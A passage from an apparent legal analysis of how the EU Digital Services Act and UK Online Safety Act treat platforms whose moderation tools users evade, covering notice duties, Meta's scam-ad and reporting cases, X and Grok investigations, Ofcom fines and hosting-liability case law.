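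Moderators often notice a new way of disguising prohibited content before anyone else in the company. Article 41 of the DSA requires very large platforms to have compliance officers who are independent of operations. The head of these officers reports directly to the management body and may warn it about risks. The DSA does not require moderators to tell the compliance officers anything, so the company has to arrange that itself. Regulators can also find weaknesses by requesting data and tests.

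It is hard to formally report a pattern under the DSA because the notice channel in Article 16 is for "specific items of information", with their exact location. Article 12 requires companies to provide a contact point that does not rely only on automated tools, but they have no express duty to investigate what users tell them. The OSA is better for this purpose because section 21 lets users complain that a provider is not meeting its section 10 safety duties and requires the provider to take appropriate action. A British user could therefore complain about the fraud classifier itself.

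### What a notice obliges a platform to do

Article 16, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), requires every host to let anyone report illegal content electronically. The form must make it easy to give reasons, the exact address of the content, a name and email address, and a statement of good faith, though people who report child sexual abuse offences need not give their name. The host must confirm receipt, decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the person its decision and how to challenge it. It must also disclose any use of software to process the notice.

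The duty to handle notices diligently matters when a platform knows its classifier has a weakness. The platform may use the classifier to sort or decide notices, but a post disguised well enough to fool it once will probably fool it again. A platform that knows this and still lets the same classifier reject notices about such posts would find it hard to argue that it handled them diligently.

A notice gives the host knowledge of a post if a diligent host could recognise from it that the post is illegal without a detailed legal examination. When a post uses coded wording, this depends heavily on what the notice contains. If a post looks like an invitation to a gardening club, a notice that only calls it a scam may not be enough, but one that explains that the club is a fake investment scheme probably is. Once moderators have read that explanation, later notices about the same phrase arguably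 do not need to repeat it, because a diligent host would remember it.

Even then, the network's 212 notices could give it knowledge of at most 212 posts. This limit matters for the hosting exemption but much less for the duty to mitigate risks.

### Meta's reporting tools

If reporting is difficult, fewer people finish the form and the platform learns of a weakness later. Suppose one in ten of those remaining gives up at each click. Of 1,000 people who start, about 810 would finish a two-click process, 314 an 11-click process and 122 a 20-click process. A platform also has little incentive to simplify reporting, since fewer notices mean fewer dated records of what it knew.

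The Commission's October 2025 findings also covered the tools for reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. It objected to unnecessary steps and to "dark patterns", interface designs that manipulate users, which Article 25 of the DSA prohibits. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*, the Commission thought the design could be "confusing and dissuading" and the tools might therefore be ineffective. Meta denied breaking the law.

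On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) lists them:

- Users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20.
- Meta will fill in details such as the post's address and the user's name for people who are signed in.
- Users will choose from common categories, such as fraud, instead of writing a legal explanation.
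- Meta will clearly separate reports of illegal content from reports of breaches of its own rules.
- It will remove manipulative language, such as prompts urging people to consult a lawyer before reporting.
- People who challenge a decision will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files.

Meta has four months to make illegal content easier to report, and the European Commission will monitor its compliance, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. That gives Meta until the end of March 2027. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) reports that the company escapes a fine.

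I expect the commitments to increase the number of notices considerably, but they may help less with posts that use coded wording. A moderator cannot learn what the code means from a category such as "fraud". Meta promised a text box in the complaints form, so a user who understands the code may be able to explain it only after Meta has rejected the report. Users can complain for at least six months after the decision.

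The European Commission had a similar concern in April 2026 about Meta's tool for reporting users under 13. It provisionally found that people needed up to seven clicks to reach the form, which Meta did not pre-fill (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### From first record to closure

The table lists the duties that apply to each step after a very large platform finds a weakness. Articles 34 and 35 do not apply to most smaller platforms, including the chat app in the running example.

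| Step | DSA duty | OSA duty |
|---|---|---|
| Record the weakness | None on discovery; platforms must keep the documents behind each risk assessment | Section 23, as part of the written record of the risk assessment |
| Rank it against others | None, though Article 34 requires assessments to consider severity and probability | None, though section 9 requires an assessment of the level of risk |
| Take interim measures | Article 35 | Section 10 |
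| Search for earlier posts | None that is explicit | Section 10, which requires systems designed to minimise the time priority illegal content stays up |
| Repair the tool | Article 35, which lists testing and adapting algorithms as an option | Section 10 |
| Retest | None that is explicit, but measures must be "effective" | None in the Act; Ofcom's Codes recommend some reviews |
| Update the risk assessment | Article 34, at the next yearly assessment | Section 9, which requires providers to keep the assessment up to date |
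| Close the case | None | None |

When the network ranks its open cases, it should weigh severity as well as volume, as it does in its risk assessment. Suppose that, besides the 2,700 coded investment offers, it had 40 altered copies of known abuse images and 9,000 disguised adverts for counterfeit handbags. It should start with the abuse images, then move on to the investment offers, and record why the handbag adverts can wait.

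Interim measures reduce harm while engineers work on the repair. The network held investment posts from new accounts for human review, but it could also have limited how often new accounts post, or stopped recommending their posts to strangers. Neither law sets a deadline for such measures. The measures also affect lawful users, and Article 14 requires the network to explain its restrictions and its use of human review, so it should describe a long-running review rule in its terms. It is less clear whether the network must give reasons to each user whose post it holds. Article 17 covers restrictions that a platform imposes because it considers a post illegal or against its terms, and the network has not yet decided that when it holds a post. Telling the user anyway seems wise when the delay lasts five hours.

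The network also has to deal with posts that got through before it knew about the wording. If it searches for them voluntarily, it then knows about each offer it finds and should remove that offer quickly.

Engineers should keep the interim measure running until they have tested the repair on fresh posts. They should also retest the classifier on plainly worded fraud and lawful posts, because retraining can make it better at catching the new disguise but worse at something else.

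### Whether to publish a weakness

A platform that publishes the details of a weakness may help attackers use it. In Sun and colleagues' tests of image hashes, attackers with full knowledge of a system did far better than those without it. But if the platform keeps everything secret, potential victims get no warning, and outsiders can't tell whether it found the weakness quickly or did anything about it.

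Much of the conflict between disclosure and secrecy disappears if the platform considers each fact separately. A hash system's matching limit is worth keeping secret, because an attacker who knows it can alter an image just enough to avoid a match. Disclosing that coded investment offers exist reveals little once fraudsters are posting 3,000 of them a month. The platform could publish the number of offers, their languages, and the dates it discovered and fixed the weakness, without listing the coded phrases. Disclosure is harder when few attackers have found a weakness, because even a general description might tell others where to look.

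Article 42(5) of the DSA lets the platform decide first what to withhold, by redacting its published reports and giving regulators the full text with its reasons. The platform may remove information if it considers that publication might weaken the security of its service, reveal confidential information, undermine public security or harm users. This applies to the risk assessment, the audit report, the mitigation measures, the platform's response to the audit, and any information about consultations.

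The word "might" sets a low bar, and the public does not see the platform's reasons for a redaction, so readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a technical detail that would help fraudsters or merely something commercially awkward. Only the regulators can check, and the Article gives outsiders no way to challenge a redaction.

Late publication also weakens the case for heavy redaction. If the network's auditor reports in September 2027, the three-month publication deadline means the public may first read about the weakness in December 2027, 15 months after the vendor's letter. By then the fraudsters will probably have changed their wording several times. In the UK, a Category 1 service publishes only a summary of its risk assessment and sends Ofcom the full record, which has a broadly similar effect.

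Researchers who request a platform's internal data under Article 40 of the DSA must promise to publish their results free of charge within a reasonable period. The platform has 15 days to object to the request on security grounds, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide. The DSA does not require researchers to warn the platform before publishing. A researcher who discovers a serious weakness would do well to follow the practice in computer security of telling the company privately, allowing a fixed time for a repair and then publishing.

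### How cybersecurity law handles the same problem

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for hardware and software products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in their products that they become aware of. Under Article 14, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

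According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the manufacturer's reporting deadline starts to run whether it learns of the weakness through a customer complaint, a media report or an internal discovery. Under Article 16 of the DSA, by contrast, a notice gives a host knowledge of one post.

The CRA also handles disclosure in stages. The reporting system must keep notifications confidential, especially when no fix exists yet, and ENISA adds vulnerabilities to a public database after the manufacturer has fixed them and agreed to their publication. In exceptional cases, the national team that first receives a report may delay passing it to teams in other countries. One reason for this caution is that a collection of unfixed flaws attracts attackers, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* observes.

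A classifier that misses coded wording would almost certainly not count as an actively exploited vulnerability under the CRA. The network's mobile app is a covered product, but software on its servers counts as part of that product only if the app could not perform one of its functions without it. The app would still show and publish posts without the classifier. More fundamentally, recital 68 describes an actively exploited vulnerability as a flaw that a malicious actor has used to cause a security breach. A fraudster who posts a coded advert uses the app as any customer does, without breaking into anything.

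The CRA requires reports of severe incidents that affect a product's ability to protect "important data or functions". The legislators can't have meant that moderation is such a function and that evasion damages its integrity, because then every spam message that slipped past a filter could be a reportable incident.

The network would have to report some related flaws. One example is a fault in the app's login that lets fraudsters take over real accounts and post scams from them, since recital 68 gives weaknesses in identification and authentication as examples. The report would cover the login fault, not the classifier's failure to catch the scams.

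The EU's other main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, requires social networks to report significant incidents. But it defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, so it is no better suited to cases where users evade moderation with coded wording.

Neither the DSA nor the OSA requires a platform to report a moderation weakness it discovers. Article 18 of the DSA imposes a similar duty, but only for suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, which a host must promptly report to the authorities. In the UK, a Category 1 service that revises its risk assessment presumably has to send Ofcom the revised record, which may be the nearest thing to a duty to report weaknesses.

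A 24-hour reporting deadline would work badly for moderation because new slang appears constantly and much of it is harmless. A duty to report only serious weaknesses that last more than, say, a month would be more workable. It would let a regulator warn other platforms that use the same classifier. In the running example, those platforms learned of the problem only because the vendor chose to write to them.

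### A timeline for one weakness

The network's records of the coded investment offers might look like this. The figures and the events are invented.

| Date | What happened | Effect of the record later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2026 | A user reports a coded offer and explains the phrase. A moderator leaves the post up. | Hurts. The notice gave enough information for a correct decision. |
| 21 August | A consumer group reports nine more offers. Moderators remove them the same day but do not tell the fraud team. | Mixed. The removals were quick, but staff understood the wording 12 days before the vendor's letter. |
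| 2 September | The vendor's letter arrives. The fraud team opens a case two days later. | Helps, although it also fixes a date from which the team knew. |
| 7 September | The team ranks the case second, behind altered abuse images, and orders a random sample. | Helps. The note gives reasons for the ranking. |
| 14 September | The review rule for new accounts is ready. An advertising manager asks the team to wait until a campaign ends on 30 September, and it agrees. | Hurts badly. |
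| 1 October | The review rule starts. | Helps, though it confirms the 17-day delay. |
| 10 November | The team updates the risk assessment, records that the rule stopped 76% of coded offers in October, and extends it to older idle accounts. | Mostly helps. Ofcom might ask why the update took ten weeks. |
| 18 January 2027 | The retrained classifier arrives. Staff test it on posts that the vendor has never seen. | Helps. |
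| February and March | Two random samples contain 56 coded offers, of which the network stopped 49 (88%). | Helps, if the record includes the uncertainty: the true rate could be anywhere from 76% to 94%. |
| 6 April | The head of fraud operations closes the case and lists what would reopen it. | Helps. |

The advertising manager's email is the most damaging record for the company in the file. Before the rule, about 90 coded offers a day got past the classifier. At October's catch rate, the rule would have cut that to about 24. Waiting 17 days therefore let through roughly 1,100 more offers, and the email shows that the company accepted this for commercial reasons. Without the email, a regulator might have assumed the delay was ordinary engineering time.

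Deleting the August records would not help the network much. The network had to send the first user a receipt and a decision, so the user has dated proof of both, and the consumer group presumably kept its own copies.

How the network defines the weakness also affects how its response looks. Suppose fraudsters adopt a new phrase in May 2027. If the team opens a new case for every phrase, its files will show a series of problems, each handled fairly quickly. If it reopens the old case, they will show that the same kind of fraud has been getting through, on and off, since the previous summer. The second record is more embarrassing but more accurate, and it gives the team a better reason to stop targeting individual phrases and rely more on signals such as account age.

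## Regulators' investigations and fines

If the Commission or Ofcom investigated the social network, the network's own timeline would be the most important evidence for both sides. To fine a company, either regulator must show that the company's response fell short of a legal standard, not just that people evaded its moderation. Both laws state that standard in very general terms.

### The tests in Article 35 and section 10

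Article 35 of the DSA requires mitigation measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and that fit the risks a platform has identified. The DSA does not define these terms, but recital 86 links proportionality to the provider's economic capacity and to avoiding unnecessary restrictions on the service. The Commission may therefore expect Meta to pay for a measure that a smaller platform could not afford, but it should not expect either to block large numbers of lawful posts.

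The Article lists examples of measures, such as adapting moderation processes, algorithms or advertising systems. A platform does not have to adopt all of them, so the Commission cannot prove a breach just by pointing to one that is missing. It has to argue that the platform's measures were not enough for the risk.

Section 10 of the OSA likewise requires proportionate measures against priority illegal content, and "proportionate systems and processes" designed to minimise how long it stays up. What is proportionate depends on the findings of the provider's latest risk assessment and on its size and capacity. One missed scam is not a breach of a duty about design. But a provider that knows its system regularly misses a certain kind of scam, and leaves it alone, will struggle to argue that the design still aims to minimise anything. (A provider that follows Ofcom's Codes has a defence that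 Article 35 doesn't offer.)

In practice, a regulator needs to show that the weakness created a real risk, that the company knew or should have known about it, and that the company failed to take a reasonable measure against it or took one too late. The network's files prove all of this for 17 days in September 2026, when the company left a finished review rule unused until an advertising campaign ended. The case is much weaker from 1 October, because the rule stopped 76% of coded offers in its first month and the company kept measuring and extending it.

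### From opening a case to a decision

The two procedures are similar, although the Commission handles only very large platforms and search engines under these rules.

| Stage | European Commission | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Before a formal case | Requests information | Requests information; may offer "compliance remediation" |
| Formal case | Opens proceedings | Opens an investigation and publishes its scope |
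| Provisional view | Issues preliminary findings | Issues a provisional notice of contravention |
| Reply | The platform may inspect the file and answer in writing; the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services | The provider may respond in full |
| End without a finding of breach | Accepts binding commitments, or closes the case | Accepts assurances or changes, or closes the case |
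| Finding of breach | Adopts a non-compliance decision, usually with a fine | Issues a confirmation decision, with a fine, required steps or both |
| Afterwards | Supervises an action plan; may impose daily penalties | May impose daily penalties or ask a court to restrict the service |

Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* describes compliance remediation as a short period in which a provider gets a last chance to fix a problem before a formal investigation. Ofcom offered it to Snap because the company had engaged constructively and seemed willing to make meaningful changes. A platform with a known weakness therefore has a good reason to answer Ofcom's first letters properly.

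In the EU, commitments and action plans can contain much the same promises, but they have different legal effects. A platform offers commitments to avoid a decision against it, as Meta did over its tools for reporting illegal content. An action plan follows a decision that the platform broke the law. Article 75 of the DSA requires the plan to include an independent audit of its other measures, and the Commission decides whether the plan is good enough.

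Neither law sets a deadline for a decision. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and issued the preliminary findings on scam advertisements 31 months later. By the time a regulator decides a case, the evasion tactic that prompted it will usually be out of use, so the regulator is better off proving that the company repeatedly failed to adapt than that it missed one phrase.

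### The Commission's case on Meta's scam advertisements

On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users of Facebook and Instagram from scam advertisements. It found millions of these advertisements, which users in the EU had seen billions of times (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). These preliminary findings are the closest any regulator has come to applying these laws to a known weakness.

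The first part concerns Article 34. The Commission considers that Meta did not properly assess how severe and probable the risk was, or sufficiently assess specific tactics that scammers used repeatedly. Its example is advertisements that use AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures and falsely suggest they made money from an investment. People who click usually arrive at a fraudulent page that may ask for their payment details.

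Facebook's published risk assessment acknowledged that people keep adapting to avoid detection. If the Commission confirms its view, such general statements will not be enough, and a platform will have to describe the tactics it keeps seeing.

The second part concerns Article 35. The Commission believes that Meta failed to learn from experience, because Meta had identified the risk, yet the risk "remained largely unchanged" over its first four yearly risk assessment reports. This argument relies on results, so it is relevant to whether "effective" requires them. It is not conclusive alone, because the risk to users would also look unchanged if the number of fraudsters doubled while Meta's controls became twice as good. Meta could show that this happened by publishing, for each year, how many scam advertisements people tried to run and what share its systems stopped.

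The Commission's fuller argument, though, is that Meta saw an unchanged risk and did not respond adequately. On that reading, "effective" requires a platform to notice when its measures aren't reducing a risk and then change them, but not to defeat fraud. A company that measures nothing would do badly under this test, and the network in the running example would do fairly well.

The Commission also objects that Meta failed "to put in place or adapt" measures to detect fake accounts that scammers created, often to post advertisements in bulk automatically. This wording covers both having no suitable detection and failing to update detection that scammers had learned to evade. The Commission does not distinguish these faults in its announcement, but it may have to in its final decision, because a company that never built a control needs a different defense from one whose control stopped working.

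The evidence came from public sources, Meta's replies to requests for information, and complaints that the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators passed on. The consumer organisation BEUC had also supplied evidence and asked the Commission to move faster, according to its *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*.

The Commission suggests that Meta could:

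- find out who is behind advertisements, for example by verifying advertisers
- let users easily report large numbers of suspected scams
- use the best available evidence on scammers' tactics in its risk assessments
- exchange warning signs with trusted third parties, including banks, before harm occurs
- train human reviewers and give them enough resources to recognise scams
- detect and act on scam advertisements more effectively, both before and after they run

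Advertiser verification and the exchange of warning signs are the most useful of these against evasion, because they don't depend on recognising a disguised advertisement. A scammer can reword an offer in a minute, but needs longer to obtain a new identity and bank account. Meta is already supposed to make reporting easier under commitments the Commission accepted three days earlier, but those concern reports of illegal content generally, not bulk reports of advertisements.

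Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The company said that in the past year it had removed 159 million scam advertisements and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams. It also said that it works with the police, verifies advertisers and uses AI to detect impersonation of celebrities. The figures show that Meta removes many scams, which the Commission need not dispute, but they don't show what share got through.

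Meta can now inspect the file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its annual revenue under the DSA, which would be more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. The amount would depend on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach. The duration would be hard to dispute because four yearly reports record the same risk.

### What Meta's internal documents add

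In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents, in articles reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In one document from late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In another, it estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements every day. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he did not give a corrected figure.

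According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. Suspected fraudsters below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more. Stone said the higher prices were meant to make these advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

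A threshold implies a judgement about costs. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, L the harm of leaving a fraudster active, and C the harm of banning an honest advertiser. Banning is the better choice on average when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Banning an advertiser and leaving it active do equal expected harm when the probability that it is a fraudster is p = C / (C + L), where C is the harm of banning an honest advertiser and L is the harm of leaving a fraudster active. A threshold of 0.95 therefore makes sense only if banning one honest advertiser does as much harm as leaving 19 fraudsters active, which is hard to defend if the fraudsters are taking people's savings. The calculation assumes that the scores are accurate, and charging suspects more reduces L somewhat because they can afford to show fewer advertisements. Meta could also have paused suspects' advertisements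 until they proved who they were, which would delay an honest business but not close its account.

A 95% threshold is not unlawful in itself, since it protects honest advertisers. But the Commission could reasonably ask why Meta did so little about advertisers scoring, say, 80%, when four in five of them were probably fraudsters. The Commission can ask this more easily about advertisements than about ordinary posts, because Meta is paid for advertisements and reviews them before they run.

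According to the documents, revenue influenced these choices. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If the Commission obtained such a document and rejected his explanation, the document would do much the same damage as the advertising manager's email in the network's file.

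Proportionality also depends on which costs count. Meta estimated, according to a later Reuters article, that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and that blocking those who remained unverified would cost up to 4.8% of its revenue. The verification cost is a little over 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue. The lost revenue could reach about $7.9 billion, but some of that money comes from scammers, and Meta can hardly count losing it as a burden. Google had by then verified more than 90% of its advertisers, which makes it difficult to call such a requirement unreasonable.

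Verification reduced scam advertisements by up to 29% in Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, but advertisers blocked in Taiwan reached more users elsewhere. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet". A regulator that required only verification would leave most scam advertisements in place.

The articles also show how public evidence can mislead a regulator. Japanese officials checked Meta's performance by searching its public archive of advertisements. Meta's staff worked out which search terms people used, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. One stated aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone correctly replied that the deletions also removed the advertisements from the platform, which is good for users, but they made the archive look cleaner than the rest of the service. For a fair estimate,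 a regulator needs a random sample or searches that the company can't predict.

It is unclear how much the Commission relied on these documents, since its announcement refers only to "publicly available external evidence". The timing suggests they had some influence. By the end of December 2025 the Commission had formally asked Meta for information on scam advertisements, and a spokesman told Reuters there were "doubts about compliance".

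The documents also suggest that fines may not deter a company of Meta's size. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements. It was earning $3.5 billion every six months from those with the highest legal risk, which, according to one document, almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. The sums are not directly comparable, because the revenue is worldwide and the Commission can punish only what happens in the EU. But a fine of the size the Commission has imposed so far would not outweigh that revenue.

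### The X fine and the Grok investigations

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. It objected to gaps in X's public archive of advertisements, to obstacles for researchers seeking public data, and to the design of X's paid blue checkmarks, which misled users about whether X had verified an account. The fine did not concern content moderation, but the first two objections are indirectly relevant to evasion because outsiders need such data to find what moderation misses.

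X has asked the EU's General Court to overturn the fine, and the US government will join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so X still had to submit an action plan, which the Commission approved in July 2026 (MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026)). X is carrying out the plan while it contests the breaches in court.

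X is also under investigation over Grok, an AI chatbot made by its sister company xAI and built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked Grok to undress or sexualise people in real photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a campaign group's figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three yearly risk reports had assessed Grok. She argues that X had to include the chatbot because it is either part of X's service or a related system. This seems right, since Article 34 expressly covers a service's "related systems". In one of the reports, X also called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated it a low risk because its controls were managing it. This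 assessment gives the Commission a useful starting point, because X recognised that offenders adapt but still relied on its controls.

Ofcom opened its own investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three weeks later, it decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). In February, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" in which its researchers would use X and Grok through Ofcom-controlled accounts and devices. This method could prove that a known weakness exists without the platform's data, but it can't show how often users exploit that weakness.

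The audit is part of an investigation that Ofcom has since narrowed. On 14 October, Ofcom decided to concentrate on X's duties about illegal content and to stop pursuing, for now, the duties to protect children from harmful content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Ofcom had found that, under specific conditions, accounts without a completed age check could still open pornographic posts behind X's age gate. Ofcom told X, which changed the system immediately. Ofcom made no finding on whether the gap was a breach, but it may return to the question.

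The age gate is probably the best illustration of how regulators currently treat a tool that people can evade. The regulator found a gap, and the company closed it at once and avoided a penalty. Users got better protection sooner than a fine would have given them, but nobody learned how large or how old a gap has to be before it breaks the law.

### Other cases in the UK

On 6 October 2026 Ofcom opened its first investigation of Meta under the Online Safety Act (Fox, 2026, *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act*). It concerns Instants, an Instagram feature launched in May for sending photos that disappear after one viewing. Ofcom is investigating whether Meta adequately assessed the risks of illegal content and the risks to children before the launch (Ofcom, 2026, *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*). Ofcom has not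 found a breach.

Ofcom's enforcement director, George Lusty, said that "significant changes to platforms must be risk assessed before they're launched" (The News International's *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature* (2026)). Meta replied that it had briefed Ofcom beforehand and that Instants blocks screenshots, resharing and forwarding, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks*. A briefing is not a written assessment, however. Blocking screenshots protects a teenager who sends a photo, but it also makes it harder for a teenager who receives an illegal one to keep evidence and report it. An assessment before launch should have weighed that protection against the difficulty of reporting.

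Ofcom has dealt with hate and terrorism content through commitments. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Investigation Into Major Social Media Platforms Over Illegal Hate Content* describes a programme to check whether the largest platforms assess and remove such content after somebody reports it. In May 2026 Ofcom accepted commitments from X on reviewing suspected illegal content that UK users report, and it should be able to check X's compliance through the company's quarterly reports. But Ofcom can learn little about evasion from those reports, because the review commitments concern posts that somebody has already reported.

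Ofcom's fines have mostly concerned more basic failures. Its *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) reports fines totalling £540,000 on 4chan, a largely anonymous message board. 4chan had not carried out an adequate illegal content risk assessment, had not set out protections in its terms of service, and had no effective age checks for pornography. Ofcom added daily penalties of up to £800 until 4chan complied. The bulletin also reports fines over age checks of £600,000 on Youngtek Solutions and £80,000 on First Time Videos, both pornography providers.

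By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total, but only two providers had paid. Their fines came to £135,000 (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*), less than 2% of the total. Most of the fined services are small and based abroad, and some have structured themselves to avoid enforcement. Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, thinks large companies are more likely to pay, partly because they usually have assets in Britain that bailiffs could seize.

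Courts can order payment firms, advertisers and internet providers to cut off a service, but only while it is still breaking its duties, so Ofcom cannot get such an order for an unpaid fine alone. Providers, like their users, can come back under another name, and Ofcom wants Parliament to make clear that one order can extend to new copies of a blocked site.

### How many decisions concern evaded tools

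The table sorts the cases by the main fault the regulator alleged or found. 4chan appears twice because Ofcom fined it for several failures.

| Main fault | Final decisions | Open, provisional or settled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate paperwork, data or disclosure | Temu's risk assessment; X's transparency failures; 4chan's risk assessment and terms; Im.ge's missing records | Meta's Instants (open); Snapchat's risk assessment (settled by assurances) |
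| Missing tools | Age checks at 4chan, Youngtek and First Time Videos | Grok's safeguards, in the EU and the UK (open); hash matching at 1Fichier and Gofile (adopted after Ofcom acted) |
| Tools that people evade, or that miss a great deal | None | Meta's scam advertisements (provisional); Temu's moderation (provisional); TikTok's age estimates (open); X's age gate (fixed, no finding) |

None of these final decisions was based on a moderation tool that people had learned to evade. The closest case is probably Ofcom's £950,000 fine on the provider of a suicide forum, which followed evidence of illegal content on the site and concerns that its measures to block UK visitors did not work consistently. But those measures restricted access to the whole site rather than moderating posts, and the fine was for failing to prevent illegal content.

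Cases about paperwork are much easier to prove. Im.ge, an image-hosting site, did not give Ofcom a record of its risk assessment, and Ofcom could establish that without examining any images. Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Im.ge and its compliance with duties* reports a penalty of £100 a day, for up to 60 days, if the site still failed to supply the information. Missing tools are nearly as easy to prove, since a regulator can visit a pornography site and see that it has no age check. They are also easy to remedy. Biometric Update's *One, two, Ofcom’s coming for you, three, four, EU’s enforcing more* reports that the file-sharing services 1Fichier and Gofile adopted perceptual hash matching after Ofcom raised serious concerns.

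To show that a working tool is inadequate, a regulator must estimate what the tool misses and argue that the company should have done better. Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* cites evidence that age-inference models like TikTok's may have failed to identify a significant proportion of children. If Ofcom finds a breach, it will have to explain how many missed children are too many, and the same reasoning would apply to missed scams or altered images. The case would not be purely about evasion, because a model can misjudge a child who is not trying to evade it.

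Decisions are also lacking partly because regulators have had little time to reach them. The OSA's illegal content duties began only in March 2025, and the Commission took about two years to fine X after opening its case. The case over Meta's scam advertisements could lead to the first final decision on evasion, but the Commission could also confirm only its criticism of the risk assessment, which is easier to prove. It split the Temu case this way, fining the company over its risk assessment in May 2026 and issuing preliminary findings on its mitigation measures almost six months later.

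## Civil liability in the EU and the UK

A fine against the social network would not compensate anyone, so people who lost money or reputation because of content that got past its filter have to sue. They usually can't win damages just by proving that the network knew people could evade the filter, because in both the EU and the UK a host's liability for users' content depends mainly on what it knew about the particular post. The main exceptions concern copyright, sensitive personal data and near-copies of content that somebody has already reported.

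### Two kinds of knowledge

Under Article 6 of the DSA, a host can lose the hosting exemption in any kind of case if it has actual knowledge of illegal content. In a claim for damages, it can also lose the exemption if it knows of "facts or circumstances" that make the illegality "apparent". A company that overlooked an obvious fraud can therefore lose the exemption if a diligent business with the same facts would have recognised it.

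A host that loses the exemption is not automatically liable. According to Recital 17, in the text published by the Council of the EU, the exemption determines only when a host cannot be liable, and other EU or national law determines when it is. The retired teacher who lost £8,000 to a coded investment offer would also have to show that the network had wronged her, for example through negligence.

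Recital 22 adds that a host does not have the relevant knowledge merely because it is aware, "in a general sense", that people also use its service to store illegal content. The network knew that nine in ten coded offers got past its classifier, which is unusually precise for general knowledge but doesn't identify any one offer.

A host gains specific knowledge of whatever its own search finds, which could discourage it from searching. Article 7 protects a diligent, good-faith search, but it doesn't excuse a host that ignores what the search finds.

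No court seems to have decided how this applies to classifier scores. If an advertisement scores 0.85 for fraud against a threshold of 0.90 and nobody looks at it, a claimant could argue that the score is a "fact or circumstance" about one specific advertisement. The company could answer that a probability does not make fraud "apparent", and that counting scores as awareness would penalise hosts for running classifiers at all. This answer is much weaker if the company acted on the score in some other way. According to internal documents that Reuters reported, Meta charged suspected fraudsters more for their advertisements, which is a decision about a particular advertiser.

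### YouTube and Cyando

The leading judgment on specific knowledge is *YouTube and Cyando* (C-682/18 and C-683/18), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave in June 2021. A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings that users uploaded, and the publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando, which ran the file-hosting service Uploaded. The Court was interpreting the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, whose hosting exemption had almost the same wording as Article 6 of the Digital Services Act.

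The CJEU held that both kinds of knowledge must relate to specific illegal content. It reasoned that the law forbids general monitoring, and that a host can remove content quickly, with due regard for freedom of expression, only if it knows which content to remove. Its test for whether a notice gives a host such knowledge is much the same as the one now in Article 16(3) of the DSA. The Court also held that YouTube's use of software to detect infringing videos did not give it knowledge of, or control over, what users uploaded.

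The Court treated general knowledge differently when it considered copyright. EU law gives authors the exclusive right to communicate their works to the public, and the Court held that a platform does not normally do this itself by hosting a user's upload. But it does if it knows or ought to know, in a general sense, that users are sharing works illegally, and it fails to take the technical steps that a diligent company in its position would take to counter infringement "credibly and effectively". A platform that communicates works in this way also loses the hosting exemption.

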